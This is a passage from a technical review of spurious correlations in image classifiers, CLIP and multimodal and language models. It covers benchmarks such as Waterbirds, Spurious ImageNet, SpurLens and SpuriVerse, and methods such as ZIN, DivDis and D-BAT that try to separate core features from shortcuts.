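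| Add random noise to the whole image | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| Add the largest gradients | 11.4 | 46.6 |

If the images are left unchanged, the network is trained to be both confident and undecided about the same picture, and detection is poor. The images therefore have to be damaged, but on Waterbirds most of the benefit does not depend on finding the bird. Shuffling a random 5% of the pixels improves detection over unchanged images by more than four-fifths as much as shuffling pixels chosen by gradient.

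The 42.6% on CelebA comes from random noise, which affects hair and background alike, so it is not evidence that destroying the core feature works. The gradient method reached 46.6% on CelebA, about nine points better than standard training with softmax confidence. The earlier doubts about using bald men as a test apply here too.

The results depend heavily on the settings. On Waterbirds, changing one training setting by a factor of five raised FPR95 from 11.4% to 34.0% in one direction and to 51.8% in the other. On CelebA, reducing the noise to a tenth of its strength raised FPR95 from 42.6% to 76.8%. The headline figures come from the settings with the best reported test results, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

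### What if the network relies on the background?

The gradient identifies the pixels that influence the network's output, which may not be the pixels that show the bird. In the earlier example with log-odds of 2·z_core + 4·z_spurious, the gradient is 2 for the bird and 4 for the background, so adding the gradient would change the background twice as much as the bird.

If a network used only the background, the gradient would be zero on the bird. The damaged picture would then show an intact pelican on a ruined lake. Training on it would make the network less confident about birds without their usual background, but would teach it nothing about a lake without a bird. ASCOOD could then strengthen the reliance on the background that it is meant to reduce.

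*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* assumes that gradients are larger on the object than on the background. This seems to hold often enough on Waterbirds, since shuffling the pixels with large gradients works better than shuffling random ones. Pretraining on ImageNet had already given the network useful features, and about 10% of the training birds were on the unusual background, which made the bird's shape useful for predicting the label. The experiments do not include a training set in which background and label always agree, where the assumption is most likely to fail. Counting how many of the selected pixels fall inside the bird outlines that come with the dataset would test the assumption more directly.

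The method also needs the core and spurious features to occupy different pixels. Water surrounds a bird, so the method can damage one and keep the other. Hair colour and gender are harder to separate, because hair itself can be a clue to gender.

Even where ASCOOD detects empty lakes, it may not help with pelicans in forests, because a network can learn to be undecided when there is no bird and still rely on the background when there is one. Its accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for standard training. If the test set had balanced backgrounds, as the original Waterbirds test set does, a network that relied much less on the background should have been more accurate.

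### What each method needs to know in advance

For a wildlife survey, the choice of method would depend on what the operators already know. If they suspect that the background is the spurious feature, they can label it, or use the image border in place of a label, and then reweight the training images. Reweighting requires examples of every combination of animal and background, since a missing group has no images to give extra weight.

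ASCOOD could still run if the data lacked a group and no one suspected the background. But the operators would have to choose the type and strength of damage, and the best choice differed between Waterbirds and CelebA. They would need real OOD images to check their choice. A survey could use its own photographs of empty lakes for this, but it could then also train on some of them directly.

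## Does the problem persist in large pretrained vision and language models?

The problem persists in large pretrained models, in different forms. CLIP, a network trained on captioned photographs, easily distinguishes an empty lake from a bird, yet it misclassifies more waterbirds on land than on water. Models that answer questions about images report absent objects 5 to 26 times as often when the objects' usual surroundings are in the picture. Language models guess confidently from common associations, and detectors of false answers work less well when the association is strong. Most of this evidence comes from models released before 2026.

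### Harmful spurious features in ImageNet

Waterbirds is artificial, but ordinary photo collections contain similar correlations. In ImageNet, about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet dataset for such features. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough alone to make a classifier predict the class. Feeders have this effect for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus plants for "koala". Classifiers label photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

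The search splits each class's logit into parts. The logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation. Neuhaus and colleagues take the terms of this sum for all training images of a class and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The logit of class k then becomes

f_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + constant

where α_l(x) is the amount that component l adds for image x. One component of "hummingbird" responds to feeders. The rest of the search has four steps:

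1. Take the 128 components of each class that vary most.
2. For each component, start from a plain grey image and change its pixels within a fixed limit so that α_l becomes as large as possible.
3. Keep the ten components whose generated images get the highest probability for the class.
4. Show a person these images, together with the five training images where α_l is largest and heat maps of the relevant pixels.

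If the grey image turns into a feeder without a bird and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature is probably harmful. The method needs a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise in step 2. One person checked all the classes in about 13 hours, and a second person reviewed the results. They agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

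Neuhaus and colleagues then built Spurious ImageNet, the dataset that Zohrabi and colleagues later used to test SPROD. It has 75 real photographs for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class. They test a network by measuring how well its probability for the class separates these photographs from ordinary test images of the class. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the 100 classes.

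| Network | Training images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 80.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Captioned web images (CLIP), then ImageNet | 87.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 91.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 94.3 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 85.0 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 91.7 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | 93.1 |

Larger training sets helped but did not solve the problem. ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with many more classes, has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing a feeder from a hummingbird. Training on two billion captioned web images helped less. Four classifiers, including a smaller ConvNeXt, helped select the photographs, so the comparison may favour networks unlike those four. Because of this selection, the dataset also cannot measure how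 often a random photograph of a feeder causes an error.

SpuFix uses the split logit to repair the network by subtracting the positive contribution of every component that people have marked as spurious. If a feeder adds 6 to the "hummingbird" logit and everything else adds 1, the logit falls from 7 to 1. For the network used in the search, AUROC rose from 63.0% to 76.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6 points. For most of the stronger networks, the gain in AUROC was less than one point.

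### CLIP detects empty lakes but still uses the background

CLIP pairs an image network with a text network, like the models that Domino uses to name clusters. To classify a photograph, it compares the image representation x with the representation t of a short text for each class:

similarity = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

The text with the highest similarity gives the class. This "zero-shot" use requires no training on the task's own images.

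Zohrabi and colleagues list two CLIP-based detectors from earlier work with AUROCs of 98.4% and 98.6% on Waterbirds landscapes. These figures are probably high because CLIP learns from captions, which requires it to distinguish lakes with birds from lakes without them. Training on Waterbirds does not require this. The exact figure depends on the evaluation, since another study measured only 90.3% for one of the two detectors.

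Zohrabi and colleagues point out that this test does not capture the original problem, because a zero-shot detector never trains on the data in which background and bird are correlated. CLIP may still have learned a similar correlation from the web. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* tested this in 2022 by measuring zero-shot accuracy in each Waterbirds group, as *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports:

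| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP's 70.1% accuracy on the worst group is within the range that standard training on Waterbirds usually reaches. A wildlife survey that used CLIP could therefore reject almost every photo of an empty lake, accept the pelican in the forest as a bird, and still label it a landbird. The background does not explain all of these errors, since CLIP also misclassifies 12% of the waterbirds on water.

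### Tests of CLIP on natural photographs

CounterAnimals is a dataset of natural photographs that shows each kind of animal against common and less common backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model lost more than 5 points of accuracy on the less common backgrounds. But two of the models still lost about 10 and 6 points when the researchers masked out the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the loss to other differences between the two sets of photographs, such as the camera's viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. The loss on CounterAnimals is therefore only an upper estimate of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

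*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes an experiment that added noise to the background of photographs of loggerhead turtles. CLIP's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. The accuracy of a network with the same design but ordinary training fell from 76.9% to 46.2%, so training on captions did not protect CLIP here. The result covers only one class, chosen as an example, and noise may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the spurious correlation.

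CLIP's robustness to spurious correlations also depends on how engineers use it. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) compared classification by text with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image representations. Classification by text was more robust to spurious correlations in one dataset, while a linear classifier for skin lesions relied on background features. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that CLIP became markedly less robust when researchers trained only a new last layer on ImageNet. A wildlife survey that trained a last layer on its own skewed photographs could therefore introduce a reliance on a spurious correlation that zero-shot CLIP did not have.

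Text also introduces weaknesses into vision-language models. Dreyer and colleagues split CLIP's representations into 30,000 components and estimated how much each contributed to the similarity between an image and a text. They found hundreds of unexpected components, often linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns or writing in the picture. Larger CLIP models also had such components.

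### Models that report objects because their surroundings are there

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested whether such models see objects that are not there. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4, a language model, suggests up to 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
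2. An object detector scores every photograph in a large collection for each of these cues.
3. The model under test answers three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and for the same number with the lowest.
4. The cue with the largest difference between the two sets becomes the object's spurious cue.

The researchers run this test separately on photographs with the object and photographs without it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

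| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 (2024) | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

A spurious cue made every model more likely to answer "yes", whether or not the object was there. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for "bird" was a feeder, much as in ImageNet.

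Choosing the largest difference exaggerates the effect. If a model recognised 85% of the objects whatever the surroundings, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 100 photographs would have a standard error of about 5 points. The largest of 20 such differences would average about 9 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues report that their gaps exceed those of a random baseline, so the effect seems real but is probably smaller than the gaps suggest. They also warn against using the figures to rank models.

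In another experiment, the researchers removed the image patches showing the object before the model processed the picture. Three models still reported the object in 32% to 50% of the photographs with strong cues and in 20% to 37% of those without. These rates may be so high because the gap left by the missing patches revealed the object's outline.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When Qwen2-VL was asked to describe the picture first, its rate of false reports when a cue was present fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but its recognition of objects that were present without their cue also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%. This looks more like a general drop in "yes" answers than better vision. Telling LLaVA to ignore misleading backgrounds nearly doubled its rate of false reports, from 12.5% to 24.6%.

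Part of the bias arises before the language model is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of an image network and found an average recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's gap on the same dataset. Better prompts cannot restore information that the image network did not capture.

### SpuriVerse

SpurLens tests only whether a model sees a particular object. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations in a wider range of questions. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and people agreed in 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is shining.

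For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the feature. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated images with the feature | Random other questions |
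|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's result on the original photographs means little, because its errors determined which photographs were in the set. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are more informative, since neither was used to select the photographs. But the comparison with random questions may overstate the effect of the misleading feature, because the selected questions may be harder for other reasons. Accuracy on the generated images without the feature would be a fairer comparison, but the published results do not include it for the 15 models.

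Not every case is a spurious correlation in the usual sense, either. In the largest category, 37% of cases, the model attends to the most prominent object instead of the one in the question. Another category includes mistaking mannequins for people, and mannequins look like people whatever their surroundings. Objects that often occur together account for 33% of cases.

Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning produced a larger gain in another model. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 11B on generated images from some of the 124 cases and tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on the original photographs but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on the random questions. They conclude that the model learned to attend to the whole scene. It may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer,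 which was wrong throughout its training set. That would also explain why it did worse on ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training set resulted in accuracies of 71.2% on the original photographs and 64.7% on the random questions.

### Multimodal models of 2026

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the only 2026 model in either of these two studies. Hosseini and colleagues added it in a later version of their paper. It reported absent objects less often than Qwen2-VL on COCO, but more often on 100 ImageNet classes, where it made false reports in 18.8% of the photographs with a cue, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL. Qwen3.5 is small, at 9 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the largest models of its year. The newest models in the SpuriVerse results are from the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on current ones.

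*ReactBench* (2026) examines how these errors arise by deleting an object from a picture and asking a model whether it is still there. A language model then sorts the false "yes" answers by the association behind them, such as between an object and its usual scene or between a whole and its parts. Its instructions say that an association caused the error, so the sorting cannot confirm that it did.

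Reasoning before answering may not prevent such errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found that reasoning steps where models made loose associations contained about five times as many false details as other steps. The rate of false details in the reasoning correlated with the rate in the final answers at above 0.96. On SpuriVerse, however, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had the highest accuracy on the generated images. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) still describes vision-language models as prone to spurious correlations, but cites a 2025 study for this.

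None of these tests measures whether a confidence score would have flagged the errors. They record only whether the answer was right.

### False statements that follow an association

Research on language models has addressed confidence more directly. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. For example, a language model may have learned that people whose surname ends in "kov" are often born in Russia. If asked where someone with such a surname was born, it may confidently name a Russian city even though it has no information about that person.

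To control the strength of the association, Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, the surname determined the associated attribute. Otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained language models on descriptions of half of these people and tried five ways to detect hallucinations:

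- perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own words a low probability
- two measures of the entropy of the model's word probabilities
- a score based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others
- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation

Some of these methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most of them, including the probe, did poorly at ρ = 0.9. The result was similar for SmolLM2, a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion parameters, after further training on the invented people.

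Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about people missing from their training data and recalled fewer facts about people in it. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. The largest language models are many times bigger, so these results don't show that scale never helps.

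### Real questions and real associations

For real models, nobody can set ρ, so Wang and colleagues measured how often the subjects of a question and its answer appear together on Wikipedia:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

If a scientist appears in 100 articles, a city in 50, and both in 30, the overlap is 30 of the 120 articles that mention either, or 25%. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B each answered the factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark ten times, and the overlap was calculated for each model's most common answer to each question.

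As the overlap increased, the models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often. Higher confidence is appropriate when the answer is true, and true answers also tend to appear alongside their subjects, so the detection results are better evidence that associations make the models confidently wrong. The researchers tested how well the five methods separated right from wrong answers by GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B within each range of overlap. All five became worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest range. However, the researchers did not vary the overlap experimentally, so other differences between the questions could contribute to this decline.

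The researchers did not run these five methods on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3, because they had only limited access to those models. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and no one seems to have published a replication on models from 2026.

Wang and colleagues also prove that confidence can fail in this way for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to training examples and approximates some very wide neural networks. Labels are +1 or −1. In one region of the input space, 99% of the examples have the same label, so the average label there is 0.98 in absolute value. In another region, the labels are random. With enough data, a model that fits every training example and still generalises gives new inputs in the first region a confidence close to 0.98. Any threshold below that accepts them as if they were training examples. Confidence could easily identify the training examples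 of a model that only memorised them, but such a model would learn nothing about new inputs.

The theorem counts any confident output for an unseen input as a hallucination, even though 99% of these outputs would be correct. It therefore distinguishes remembered answers from guesses, whether or not the guesses are right. Similarly, for the invented people, a guess based on the surname would be right at least 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. High confidence in such a guess is justified on average, but it doesn't help identify the exceptions, such as a person with a Russian surname who was born in Lisbon.

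## Can any uncertainty signal from the training data alone separate spurious from core features?

No uncertainty signal from the training data alone can separate spurious from core features if the two agree on every training image. A rule based on either feature then fits the data equally well, and any uncertainty about an image where they conflict comes from the learner's prior assumptions. A few counterexamples, meaning training images where the features conflict, can separate the rules in principle, but trained networks often memorise these images. Even many counterexamples are not always enough, because processes with different core features can produce the same data. Several methods therefore add outside information, such as unlabelled images from the new setting and a few labels from a person.

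### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose every zero in a set of handwritten digits is red and every one is green. A classifier could learn the colour rule, "red means zero", or the shape rule, "round means zero". Bayes' rule gives the odds of the colour rule against the shape rule after training:

odds after training = prior odds × P(labels | colour rule) / P(labels | shape rule)

Both rules predict the same label for every training image, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, no matter how many more images of the same kind are added. For a green zero, the rules give opposite answers, and the learner's confidence depends entirely on its prior odds. If its prior treats both rules as equally likely, it assigns equal probability to zero and one. If its prior strongly favours simple features such as colour, it is confident that the digit is a one.

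Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the same point in *Diversify and Disambiguate* about all classifiers whose average loss on the training distribution is below a small ε. These classifiers make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so held-out images from the same source cannot show which one to prefer.

### How much a counterexample is worth

Now suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the colour rule. The training set contains one green zero, labelled "zero". The shape rule gives this label a probability of 95% and the colour rule gives it 5%, so this example multiplies the odds in favour of the shape rule by 19. The table shows what an ideal learner would conclude about a new green zero.

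| Counterexamples in training | Odds | Probability that the label is "one" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 for colour | 94% |
| 1 | About 5 to 1 for colour | 81% |
| 2 | About 4 to 1 for shape | 24% |
| 3 | About 69 to 1 for shape | 6% |

One counterexample makes the learner less confident, and two reverse its answer. The Waterbirds training set has 240 minority images. If the learner had to choose only between a background rule and a shape rule, these images would outweigh any reasonable prior preference for the background rule.

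### Why trained networks may not learn from counterexamples

Besides the colour and shape rules, a large network can learn others, such as "use colour, except for these particular images". That rule fits the counterexamples as well as the shape rule does but still misclassifies a new green zero as a one. An ideal learner could have a prior that penalises every exception, but large networks can often memorise exceptions easily, as the earlier experiments on network size showed.

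*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that its networks often classified all minority training images correctly, yet did poorly on the minority groups in validation and test data. The networks relied almost entirely on the spurious feature when it was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity.

The same problem affects active learning, in which a model selects images for a person to label. A common strategy is to pick the images the model is least certain about. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) show in *Active Learning of Robust Models* why this can miss the most useful images. They trained a max-margin classifier on points with one core and one spurious feature, and treated points near its boundary as uncertain. When the features were strongly correlated, the boundary tilted, and the classifier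 was wrong in large regions far from it. The strategy would have selected points near the boundary that the classifier already got right, and labeling them would have improved it little.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead average the uncertainty over all images from one source, such as a country, and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. Portugal and Spain may have similar birds in similar places, while Iceland differs from both. If the model is less certain about Icelandic photographs on average, the method requests labels for those, even if the model is less certain still about one photograph from Spain. They report better worst-group accuracy than with standard active learning. The method works only if average uncertainty rises where the correlation breaks. A classifier that used only the background would be just as confident about Icelandic waterbirds on land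 as about Spanish landbirds on land.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) proposes using epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself rather than about noisy labels, to learn about the minority groups. Estimating it requires no group labels. The method can work only if this uncertainty is higher on minority images, and the tilted boundary shows that it need not be.

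### Identical data with different core features

The calculation with 5% noise assumed that both rules were equally accurate apart from their mistakes about colour or shape, but in practice the core feature may predict the label less well than the spurious one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses such a case to show that input–label pairs alone are not enough to identify the core feature, even when the training set contains many counterexamples.

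In their example, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. The data come from two environments of equal size, but the learner sees only the pooled images. Two different processes could have produced them:

| Process | Agreement of shape with label | Agreement of colour with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is core | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
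| Colour is core | 80% in one environment, 70% in the other | 85% in both |
| Pooled data from either process | 75% | 85% |

In the pooled data, every combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency under the two processes. Shape and colour indicate different labels in 32.5% of the images, and the label matches colour in about two thirds of these. A learner that uses these images to choose between the features will choose colour, which is right for one process and wrong for the other. With a record of which environment each image came from, the learner could identify which feature had a stable relation to the label.

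Lin and colleagues prove a general version. They define the core features as the direct causes of the label and assume that the data come from a mixture of environments. They show that for any process that generates such data, another process produces the same distribution of inputs and labels, but some of the first process's spurious features are core features in the second. Without a further assumption, an algorithm given only this distribution must therefore fail for at least one of the two processes.

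They tested this on coloured digits. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
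| Standard training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Environment inference and Learning from Failure each did well on only one dataset. Learning from Failure gives more weight to images that a simple network gets wrong. Environment inference assumes that its first network learns the spurious feature. This assumption is often reasonable for photographs of birds, but it would be harmful in a program that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

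The theorem shows that the training data cannot confirm such assumptions. They can still be useful, but an engineer has to justify them from knowledge of the task.

### When metadata can reveal the core feature

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, replaces environment labels with metadata such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns to divide the images into environments using only this metadata, and penalises features whose relation to the label changes between them:

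R(shared) + λ · Σ [R_k(shared) − R_k(own)]

Here R(shared) is the loss of one classifier used for all images, R_k(shared) is its loss in environment k, and R_k(own) is the loss of a classifier fitted to that environment alone. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, separate classifiers can use colour better than a shared one, so the penalty is positive. ZIN searches for the division that maximises the penalty and for the features that keep the total small.

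Lin and colleagues prove that this finds the core features if the metadata meet two conditions:

- Once the core features are known, the metadata give no further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the metadata changes its relation to the label.

Both conditions are also necessary. The proofs assume, among other things, that the classifiers are flexible enough and that every feature adds some information about the label. They cover selecting features from a list and combining features linearly, but not the general nonlinear features that deep networks learn.

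The first condition excludes any division based on the label. It also excludes choosing each training image's environment freely, as environment inference does, because the resulting division can depend on the label.

In one experiment, networks were trained to recognise smiles in CelebA, where gender was the spurious feature. ZIN did not receive gender but could use other annotations, such as age and eyeglasses. With one annotation, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as standard training. Accuracy rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with the true gender labels. However, one of the seven annotations, high cheekbones, may itself depend on smiling and so violate the first condition.

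Another task was to identify land cover in Africa from satellite data after training only on other regions. Accuracy was 58.3% with standard training, 62.5% when ZIN used climate and 66.1% when it used location. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result for climate to a violation of the first condition, since climate helps predict which plants grow in a place.

### Ensembles can agree on the same shortcut

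An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting weights. If the networks disagree about an image, the ensemble is uncertain. A common measure of the disagreement is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If one network gives "waterbird" a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%, their average is 50% and their disagreement is 0.92 bits, out of a maximum of 1. If both give it 99%, the disagreement is zero, whether or not they are right.

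The networks in an ensemble may all learn the same shortcut, because training favours simple features whatever the starting weights. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set. An ensemble of two networks classified only 34.8% of the worst test group correctly. Choosing the better network with labelled images from the new setting raised this to 36.0%, so neither network had learned a good alternative to the background.

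Ensembles do not always agree, however. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained groups of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three classes. In some versions, they coloured the training images by class. They then tested the networks on uncoloured zeros. When the colour shortcut was strong enough, each network gave a confident answer, but the networks disagreed almost as much as possible. Without the shortcut, disagreement varied widely between images.

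This result does not show that disagreement between networks would flag an image of an empty lake. The zeros lacked the colours the networks had learned to use, so they are more like the cat indoors. Wimmer and colleagues also found that the networks began to agree again when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in every training image. They note that all members of an ensemble can adopt the same shortcut.

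### Bayesian networks depend on the prior

A Bayesian neural network averages predictions over many possible settings of its weights, giving more influence to settings that are plausible under both the prior and the data. If the spurious and core features always agree in training, the prior determines how much each feature influences the average. This prior is defined over weights rather than features. Even a simple prior that treats all weights alike can strongly favour a spurious feature such as the background, because a network may need smaller weights to use it.

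*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) compared Bayesian neural networks with ordinary single networks and with ensembles on handwritten digits. In the training images, ten pixels revealed the class perfectly. With a standard Gaussian prior, the Bayesian networks were more accurate than single networks on the shifted test images with both network designs. With a convolutional design, the usual kind for images, they were significantly less accurate than an ensemble, which reached 73.0%. With a simpler, fully connected design, the ensemble reached 88.7%. The paper's own prior, designed for other kinds of shift, did not help with either design.

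These figures show that averaging over weights can reduce the damage, since a network that used only the ten pixels would have learned nothing about digits. But they measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the remaining errors had low confidence.

### DivDis trains classifiers to disagree

Since networks trained alike may learn the same rule, Lee and colleagues train them to learn different ones. Their method, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), needs labelled training images and unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will work. It uses one network with several last layers, or heads, each of which gives its own prediction. The heads together minimise

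Σ loss(f_i) + λ₁ · Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ · Σ KL(p(f_i) ‖ p(y))

The loss makes every head fit the training labels. The mutual information I measures how much head i's answers reveal about head j's on the unlabelled images. The last term keeps the share of each label in a head's answers close to the expected share p(y), so that a head cannot give every unlabelled image the same label.

Suppose the unlabelled images contain red zeros, green zeros, red ones and green ones in equal numbers. If one head follows colour and the other follows shape, knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so the mutual information I is zero. If both follow colour, I is 1 bit, even if they always give opposite answers. Because two heads can disagree on every image while both using colour, DivDis rewards independence instead of maximum disagreement.

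DivDis trains several plausible classifiers, called heads, but training doesn't show which is right. The method therefore finds the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of these images, and DivDis keeps the head that classifies them most accurately. With 16 labels, it reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group without any minority images in the labelled training set. With four labels, it outperformed two alternatives trained on 128 labelled images from the new setting.

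The unlabelled images in this experiment came from the Waterbirds validation set, where half the birds are on the unusual background. A wildlife survey might have to collect many more pictures to get a comparable set.

DivDis was less successful on CelebA. On the usual version of the dataset, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, whether or not it used group labels to choose its settings. Just Train Twice did much better than DivDis when both used these labels, but worse when neither did.

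### D-BAT trains one classifier after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a similar method called D-BAT. It starts with standard training, then trains another classifier to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the original on unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty for agreement on one image is

−log[p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the original and the new classifier's probabilities. If the original gives an image a 99% probability of being a waterbird and the new one does too, the penalty is 3.9. If the new one gives "landbird" 99%, the penalty is only 0.02.

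Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in the simple colour-and-shape case, the classifier that minimises the D-BAT objective uses only shape. They assume that both features predict every training label, that the original classifier uses only colour, and that the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the better of the two classifiers that D-BAT trains. Spurious and core features agree completely in the training data of the first three tasks. The last column shows results when the unlabelled images come from a different source than the test images.

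| Task | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Digits with coats and dresses | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digits with cars and trucks | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – |
| Tumour tissue | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

Standard training reached 27.1% on coloured digits in the last column's setting, which used fewer digits. D-BAT's gains are large even in that setting, but the results on cars and trucks show that the choice of unlabelled images can matter a lot.

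Disagreement between the classifiers also provides an uncertainty signal. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and used images from the other five as the unlabelled data. On photographs from CIFAR-100, ordinary ensembles were often more than 90% confident, while D-BAT was less than 70% confident on most. The ordinary ensembles didn't use the unlabelled images, so part of D-BAT's advantage may come from the additional data. The photographs also had no deliberate spurious feature, so the experiment doesn't test inputs like the empty lake.

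D-BAT can fail if the unlabelled images differ from the training images in some obvious way. The new classifier can then learn to tell the two sets apart and contradict the first classifier only on the unlabelled images, without learning anything about the core feature.

### The unlabelled images have to break the correlation

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) tested D-BAT and DivDis on digits paired with cars and trucks, varying how often the digit agreed with the vehicle in the unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when they never agreed, because it rewards models for making different predictions on every image, while DivDis worked best when they agreed half the time, because it rewards independent predictions. Away from its best setting, each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy, and neither did better than guessing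 when digit and vehicle always agreed.

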